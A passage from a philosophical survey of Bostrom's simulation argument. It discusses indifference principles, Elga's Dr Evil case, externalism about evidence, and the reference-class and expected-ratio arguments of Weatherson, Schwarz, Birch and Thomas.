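Chalmers then has to connect this narrow group to the much larger group of people with roughly similar experiences, whose simulated fraction one might estimate. He argues that the expected fraction of simulated people must be the same in both. If it differed, something in his experience would be a sign of being simulated or unsimulated, and his definition of the larger group already takes all such signs into account. In the world of 100 people, the me-like group has one member, so its simulated fraction is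 either 1 or 0. An expected fraction of 0.9 therefore means that C fell to a simulated person with probability 0.9. Chalmers's argument is a good reason for choosing that number, but it is an argument about evidence and not part of the indifference rule.

Some philosophers reject the rule even for exact duplicates. Chalmers describes a thought experiment by Adam Elga in which Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. Under the rule, Dr Evil should think he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as to be the original, so he should not press it. Many philosophers reply that the original has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers therefore defends only a presumption that one should be indifferent among me-like beings unless there is a special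 reason to favour some of them. Differences in their evidence might be such a reason.

### Do simulated people have our evidence?

Both sides have so far treated evidence as a matter of experience, but externalists about evidence think that a person's evidence also depends on the world around them. On their view, seeing a dagger gives you different evidence from hallucinating one, even if you can't tell which you are doing. Weatherson says the same may hold for seeing a dagger and having the simulated counterpart of that experience. A simulated person might not know that their evidence differs from an unsimulated person's, but on this view people do not always know exactly what their evidence is.

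Weatherson gives a second version that does not depend on distant objects. W. V. O. Quine held that evidence consists of stimulations of the sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes the fact that light is striking her eyes in a certain way, she must be unsimulated, because a simulated person has only simulated eyes. In the world of 100 people, this would exclude all 90 simulated people. Weatherson does not insist that either view is correct. He objects that Bostrom needs to argue that people with the same experiences have the same evidence, and has not clearly done so.

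The theory of meaning offers an answer to the point about eyes. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that when Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, believes that he has hair, his belief is true, even though his real body is bald. Neo has spent his life in the simulation, so his word "hair" refers to the simulated hair he has always dealt with. An outsider can correctly say that simulated hands are not real hands, but if we are simulated, what we have always called real hands are made of bits. Thomas applies this to eyes. Whether or not we are simulated, our word "eyeballs" refers to the organs that people in our world see with, so having eyeballs is not evidence either way.

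This works well for things a person deals with every day, provided that the simulation is detailed enough and the person has always lived in it. According to Chalmers, someone who entered a simulation yesterday and thinks they are in Las Vegas is wrong, because their words still refer to the world outside. A simulation may also leave out distant things, which is why Thomas tests externalism on the vast, lifeless universe rather than on eyes. The theory is also controversial. Terence Horgan and Christopher Peacocke have argued against Chalmers's view that a simulated world would be real to its inhabitants.

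Bostrom's reply to externalism does not rely on it. In a passage Thomas quotes, Bostrom says that "illusions are ubiquitous" in a world where simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, because almost everyone there has perceptions that, taken at face value, mislead them about certain facts. If we knew we lived in such a world, looking at a dagger would no longer be enough to tell us that an unsimulated dagger was there.

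In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) develops this reply through a series of cases. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the world's population, chosen at random, has just taken an undetectable drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if you did not take the drug and the cat is real, you should be only 50 per cent confident that you are seeing it. Or suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms. Looking at a real zebra, you should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. The same is true if the holograms fill every zoo in nine out of ten countries and you don't know whether yours is one of them. Chalmers sees no relevant difference when the countries become worlds and the holograms become simulated tables.

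Most externalists can accept this, because they already allow that further information can defeat the evidence of the senses. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio is an exception. She holds that a person looking at a real zebra may still know that it is a zebra after learning about the holograms, but that it would be unreasonable for them to go on believing it. Her view might likewise allow an unsimulated person to know that they are unsimulated, though believing it would still be unreasonable.

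The people in these cases have learned how common the illusions are, whereas nobody knows that f_sim is high. But a doubt can weaken evidence without amounting to knowledge. Suppose you think there is a one in three chance that a zoo uses holograms for nine of its ten zebras, and that otherwise it uses none. You should then be 30 per cent confident that the zebra in front of you is a hologram. Externalism therefore offers less protection against the argument than it first seems to, unless a person's evidence keeps its full force even when they have good reason to distrust it.

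### Schwitzgebel and the sequence approaching 100 per cent

In a blog post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) raised the externalist worry with a different comparison. Most people who have thought they were Napoleon were wrong, but it hardly follows that Napoleon did not know who he was. Likewise, if you were dreaming 10 per cent of the times you thought you were awake, it is not obvious that you should now be only 90 per cent confident that you are awake.

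Bostrom answered by email with his sequence of worlds, arguing that as the simulated share of people approaches 100 per cent, credence in SIM should approach 1. Schwitzgebel rejected this inference because, however many people are simulated, a single unsimulated person's grounds for thinking themselves unsimulated may be quite different from everyone else's. He argued that if 10,000 deluded people have thought they were Napoleon, the real Napoleon need not lower his credence that he is Napoleon to 1 in 10,000. Schwitzgebel acknowledged that the two cases differ in important ways.

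One difference between the Napoleon case and the simulation case favours Bostrom. Napoleon could check his belief by seeing that an army obeyed him, which is evidence a deluded man usually lacks. Simulators could copy the army as well, so a simulated Napoleon would have the same evidence as the real one.

Bostrom explained that he meant credence should vary continuously with the situation, since otherwise it would have to jump to 1 when the last unsimulated person disappeared. He had not meant a slippery slope, in which each world is as good as the next. He asked Schwitzgebel to imagine somebody who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If they bet every day, at long odds, that they were outside, they would soon lose their children's college funds.

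An externalist can say that one should bet on being outside only on the days when one is outside, and nobody who followed that advice would lose money. But the person in the example can't follow it, and will either make the same bet every day or vary it for reasons unrelated to where they are. Like the sequence itself, the example counts against a credence that stays at 0 until everyone is simulated, but not against other rules that rise continuously to 1.

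### Starting from unequal credences

Wolfgang Schwarz arrives at one such rule by rejecting indifference at the start, whereas Weatherson was willing to grant it. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), he argues that sceptical scenarios should have very low prior credence even when they fit all our evidence. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that they are directing troops on a Napoleonic battlefield while seeming to type in a café. Schwarz puts most simulations in the same category. Even if Chalmers is right that simulated people's everyday beliefs are true, a simulation involves a hidden layer of reality, and Schwarz thinks we should not believe in extra layers without need. Simulated and unsimulated people can exist in the same world, so this means giving less credence to being a particular simulated person than to being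 a particular unsimulated person in that world, which the bland indifference principle forbids.

Suppose someone thinks they are a millionth as likely to be any particular simulated person as to be any particular unsimulated one. If f_sim is 0.999, their credence in SIM is only about 0.001. Their credence reaches one half when there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, and 1 when everybody is simulated. The sequence of worlds therefore does not refute this person, though Bostrom's betting argument still counts against them.

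Schwarz admits that his argument begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated, and says one should not try to argue with a sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts. He also thinks our experiences are richer and more coherent than most programs would produce. He rejects the reply that simulators would want coherent experiences, because we are not entitled to assume anything about what simulators want, or even that anybody is running the simulation. This answer applies to simulations in general, but it is harder to accept for ancestor-simulations, which by definition copy a civilisation's past in detail.

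Weatherson's conclusion is more modest than Schwarz's. He says that Rat may be confident that she is unsimulated, not that she should be. He finds it plausible that a high credence is permissible when there is no good reason against it, and he thinks the indifference principle has not provided one. But if Rat accepts that f_sim is above 0.9 and is still confident that she is unsimulated, she must either have thought from the start that she was less likely to be any given simulated person than any given unsimulated one, or think that her evidence strongly favours being unsimulated.

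## How much like us must the people counted be?

The smallest reference class contains only people whose experiences one could not tell apart from one's own. In *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Brian Weatherson (2004) argued that no larger class is relevant. He knew that he was not feeling cold, so he was not as likely to be one conscious being as any other. A more plausible rule would spread his credence over the beings whose experiences he could not distinguish from his own. But experience is so varied that there is probably no other such being, simulated or not. In that case everyone in the class is unsimulated, and he can be certain that he is too.

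A reader objected that experiences can be unique and still be simulated. Weatherson replied that he was assuming he was unsimulated until somebody proved otherwise. He thought this was fair because the simulation argument claims to start from our ordinary beliefs. Without the assumption that they are unsimulated, someone who is the only member of their class can't tell by counting whether they are simulated, so the narrowest class supports neither SIM nor its denial.

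### Exact duplicates

Even where duplicates exist, philosophers disagree about whether to divide credence equally among them. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that we should. He holds that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. He thinks it would be absurd to extend this rule to predicaments in different worlds, because we would then have to take the possibility that we are brains in vats as seriously as our ordinary picture of the world.

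Elga's argument concerns a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and they make an exact duplicate of him however it lands. Both men then wake up. Elga claims that Al's credence in heads should be 0.1, and that it should stay at 0.1 if he learns that he is Al. The same holds if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. It follows that "tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" are each nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". Tails has a probability of 0.9, so each of the two tails cases gets 0.45. "Heads and I am Al" gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al should therefore be 0.5.

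To defend the claim about the mixed information, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one man wake: Al after heads, the duplicate after tails. He says that waking tells the man nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should remain 0.1. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this is circular. If Al would otherwise be 90 per cent confident that he is Al, then his credence in heads when he wakes should be

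(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

It stays at 0.1 only if he divides his credence equally from the start, and Elga set out to prove that he should. They still regard equal credence as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either man.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the default. He argues that we have good reason to assign each roulette outcome a particular probability, but no such reason for a nuclear attack on an American city this century. He thinks Al's uncertainty about who he is resembles the nuclear case. Al can treat his two possible identities alike without giving each a credence of 0.5. For example, his credence in each could range from 0.2 to 0.8. If he then learns that he woke alone, the coin becomes uncertain in the same way, because it landed heads if and only if he is Al.

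Equal credence also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and keeps wiping each copy's memory forever, so that every stretch of every life feels the same. If Morgan learned that she was copy number 57, equal credence would make her certain that she had had more than 57 wipes, since only 58 of the infinitely many possible totals are no larger than 57. The same goes for any other copy number. But if she learned her number of wipes instead, she would be certain that her copy number was at least as large. She can avoid contradiction only by giving up the principle that if she would have the same credence in something whichever answer to a question she learned, she should have that credence already. In the FAQ, Bostrom proposes handling infinite populations by taking the fraction of observers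 of a given kind within a sphere and letting the sphere grow without limit.

With Weatherson's ranges, having many simulated duplicates would not be enough to justify being almost certain of SIM. But a range from near 0 to near 1 also gives no reason to be confident that one is unsimulated.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes an argument for indifference that resembles Bostrom's sequence of worlds. The argument starts from a case in which I am certain that I am not simulated and moves by small steps to a general rule. According to the paper, I could be certain of this only if I believed that experiences like mine are impossible in a simulation. That is a belief about what simulations can do, and my credence in it would not approach 1 however far unsimulated people outnumbered simulated ones.

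### Books, specks of light and tentacles

Bostrom's argument also has to cover people whose experiences differ. Suppose that humans are the only intelligent species and that our descendants will simulate billions of people. All of these people are squid-like beings with tentacles who believe they live early in their own history. I have arms, so I am not one of them. Now suppose that our descendants simulate the twenty-first century in detail instead, but no record of my bookshelf survives, and no simulated person sees the books I see. By the same reasoning, I could conclude from my shelf that I am not simulated.

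The books seem a much worse reason than the tentacles. Suppose a scientist's machine scans her and creates nine simulated people whose experiences match hers exactly, except for the random specks of light in her visual field. If she could use the specks to rule out being simulated, then learning from a student's note that the machine now copies the specks too should raise her credence in SIM from 0 to 0.9. It is hard to believe that the specks matter so much. Yet specks, books and tentacles are all differences in what people observe, and anyone who uses a reference class has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

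One can avoid that decision by starting from prior credences about whole worlds. Suppose there is one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one of the ten contains a particular set of books on a shelf. Before seeing anything, I have no reason to expect the books in one history more than another, so I should give the ten possibilities equal credence. In nine of them, the owner of the books is simulated. Later seeing the books on my own shelf doesn't favour any of the ten, because all of them contain somebody who sees those books. My mistake was to start with the books already in the unsimulated history, without considering the alternatives. Rat needed the same kind of prior judgement about who was likely to have had her evening with the vodka.

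The usual argument is that, on our own picture of the world, we don't know which person we are. This one instead requires us to give comparable credence to other pictures with the same structure, which makes the squid-like people relevant after all. In one kind of world, humans simulate squid-like people who wrongly expect to simulate some third species. In another, some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-like people. Unless the first kind of world is much more probable to begin with, having arms is no better evidence of being unsimulated than having the books.

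This kind of argument explains why small differences shouldn't matter, but it is less bland than Bostrom's principle, because deciding which worlds have the same structure brings back the old problem of how to divide up the possibilities. A large number of worlds can also outweigh the low probability of each one. If each of a thousand worlds in which I am simulated is a tenth as probable as the one world in which I am not, together they are a hundred times as probable. Someone who also compared worlds with very different populations this way could become nearly certain of SIM even if all the scientific evidence suggested that simulations were impossible.

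*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* describes a related method, which Neal proposed in 2006. The method uses everything a person knows, including their biography, and needs no reference class. It still requires prior credences about what the world might be like.

### Evidence about computers and evidence about hands

A wide class raises a different difficulty, because it may include people whose simulators have misled them about physics. Birch argues that Bostrom has to be sceptical about some of our evidence while relying on the rest. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

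- Good Evidence: scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
- Impoverished Evidence: my evidence does not support any empirical claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
- Parity of Evidence: my access to the facts about my own physical makeup is at least as good as my access to the facts about the limits of computing.

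Bostrom needs Good Evidence to estimate how many simulations a mature civilisation could run, and Impoverished Evidence to justify using the bland indifference principle. Parity of Evidence is plausible in itself, because it would be strange to know what a planet-sized computer could do without knowing whether one has hands.

In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the general worry by arguing that one of his three propositions is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are, then the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one. If we are not, then our evidence about computing is reliable and the argument proceeds as before. Birch considers a version of this answer and finds that it establishes only a weaker, four-part claim, that I am simulated or one of the original three propositions is true. Being simulated has to be a separate possibility because I could be simulated in a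 world where simulated people are rare, perhaps because simulating me takes a computer the size of a galaxy.

To get a credence in SIM from the four-part claim, Bostrom would need a new rule:

Cr(SIM | if I am unsimulated, then f_sim = x) ≥ x

Birch doubts this rule and offers a variant of the gene example. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Unless you have a reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the figure. But any such reason is also evidence about whether you carry the sequence, so you should not rely on the frequency alone.

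However, the new rule follows from the bland indifference principle. The supposition is true if either f_sim is x, in which case the principle gives SIM a credence of x, or f_sim is something else and I am simulated, in which case the credence is 1. Any average of x and 1 is at least x, so Birch must deny that the original principle applies to people with our evidence. He has some grounds for this, since our estimate of f_sim is more likely to be accurate if we are unsimulated.

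Birch also considers an attempt to deny Parity of Evidence. It holds that if we are simulated, the computers around us are virtual machines, and the hardware running them must be at least as powerful. What we learn about computing would then set a lower bound on what is possible outside the simulation. He replies that simulators could create the appearance of enormously powerful machines by giving one observer the right experiences, without running any such machine. A simulated person could safely infer only that reality allows at least one simulation. This reply seems right, because Bostrom's estimates depend on planet-sized computers that nobody in our world has built.

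Birch allows an exception for exact duplicates. Suppose an unsimulated person has learned physics from reliable experiments and has a simulated duplicate. Both have the same beliefs about physics, so not knowing which of them I am does not undermine those beliefs. But if I knew that bananas were a different colour for the duplicate, I would lose my grounds for believing anything about the colour of bananas. Simulated people need not be duplicates for the argument to work, but their evidence about computing would have to be as reliable as an unsimulated person's. Birch sees no reason to expect simulators to give them such reliable evidence.

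### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas agrees that it is hard to find evidence that most people are simulated without first assuming that one is unsimulated. If I discovered that the people in my world create huge numbers of simulated people, this would be evidence about the overall ratio only if my world were unsimulated. His main premise is therefore that, supposing I am unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in the reference class is high. The expected ratio is an average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be high even if the actual ratio is probably zero.

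Thomas's class consists of people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Descendants who simulated their own past would create people in this class, possibly in enormous numbers. He also assumes a form of indifference: if all I knew were that I belonged to the class and that its ratio of simulated to unsimulated members was r, the odds that I was simulated should be r to 1.

In his example, there are two possibilities if I am unsimulated. With probability 0.9, the class contains no simulated people. With probability 0.1, it contains 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is

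0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

If the possibility that the ratio is 100 and I am unsimulated has a weight of 1, then the possibility that the ratio is 0 and I am unsimulated has a weight of 9. By indifference, the possibility that the ratio is 100 and I am simulated has a weight of 100. The odds that I am simulated are therefore at least 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, so my credence in SIM is at least 10/11.

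The general proof works in the same way. For each possible ratio r, being simulated in a world with that ratio is r times as probable as being unsimulated in one. Adding up the probabilities of being simulated and dividing by the total probability of being unsimulated gives the expected ratio. The odds of being simulated could be higher than this, because these cases may leave out some possibilities, such as everybody in the class being simulated.

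Thomas's conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom could give a third of his credence to a high ratio and a third to SIM, but in Thomas's example, giving a high ratio a one-in-ten chance if I am unsimulated makes SIM more than 90 per cent probable. Thomas's argument also largely avoids Birch's objection, because it uses evidence about computing only on the supposition that I am unsimulated, when that evidence describes the unsimulated world. He doesn't need to trust the evidence if I am simulated. He still has to show that the rest of my evidence does not reveal whether I am simulated.

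To keep their credence in SIM at 0.1, someone could instead lower the probability they give the high ratio, on the supposition that they are unsimulated, from one in ten to at most one in 900. Thomas's proof doesn't exclude this. But without learning anything new about our descendants, they would have to become almost certain that our descendants will not run such simulations.

### How much evidence to put into the class

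Thomas calls a class admissible if my further evidence changes neither the odds that I am simulated nor the expected ratio supposing I am unsimulated. This need only hold approximately. My name and address don't seem relevant to either, and he can include any relevant evidence in the definition of the class. Each addition makes the class more clearly admissible but may also lower the expected ratio. If the class contains only people with exactly my total evidence, it is trivially admissible, but our descendants are unlikely to simulate many such people, or perhaps any. If it contains nearly everyone who has ever lived, the expected ratio may be high, but much of my evidence remains outside the definition and could matter. The argument could tolerate a good deal of such evidence if the expected ratio were extremely high.

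In Thomas's hardest case, I am unsimulated and know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. Most simulated worlds would probably only appear to be vast and lifeless. If the class includes only people in worlds that really are vast and mostly lifeless, the expected ratio falls. If it also includes people in worlds that only appear that way, what I know about the universe is further evidence that I am unsimulated, so the class is not admissible.

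One could try to argue that simulated worlds are often vast and lifeless too. If that fails, Thomas sees three other possible responses, without committing to any. One is available to internalists about evidence, who can say that we know only that the universe appears vast and lifeless, and that it appears that way to simulated people too.

Thomas prefers externalism, so he also considers whether anything could keep me from knowing that the universe is as it seems. Bostrom's remark about ubiquitous illusions does not settle the question, because Thomas's argument does not assume that most people are simulated. But if the class includes everyone to whom the universe appears vast and lifeless, the expected ratio is still high, so those appearances by themselves strongly favour SIM. If no simulated world is really vast and lifeless, the appearances also make it improbable that mine is. Thomas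 thinks this could be enough to keep me from knowing that my world is vast and lifeless.

In his last suggestion, he concedes that an unsimulated person may be in a position to know that the universe is vast and lifeless, and so have strong evidence of being unsimulated. But he suggests it might still be reasonable for them to stop believing it, because appearances point so strongly the other way. This preserves the advice to take SIM seriously, but gives up Thomas's original conclusion that one's evidence strongly favours SIM.

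### If we found simulations running

Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both claimed that discovering many simulations, or being about to run them, should make us confident that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees. Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs another 100, and those run none. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 (about 99 per cent) run no simulations, but the unsimulated world does. If every world has the same population, the odds that I am simulated are 10,100 to 1 before I look for simulations, and 100 to 1 after I find that my world runs some.

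If I learn only that a laboratory appears to be running simulations, the odds of SIM rise only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to see such a laboratory. Thomas sees no reason to think they are. He also cannot simply apply his own argument with a higher expected ratio, because the discovery is now part of my evidence and may make the old class inadmissible. If he narrows the class to people who have made such a discovery, the expected ratio in that class need not be higher than before.

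The discovery could matter more if the simulations contained exact duplicates of me. Elga retells the philosopher Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that a great many of the brains have experiences indistinguishable from his own, Elga's principle implies that he should be confident that he is one of them.
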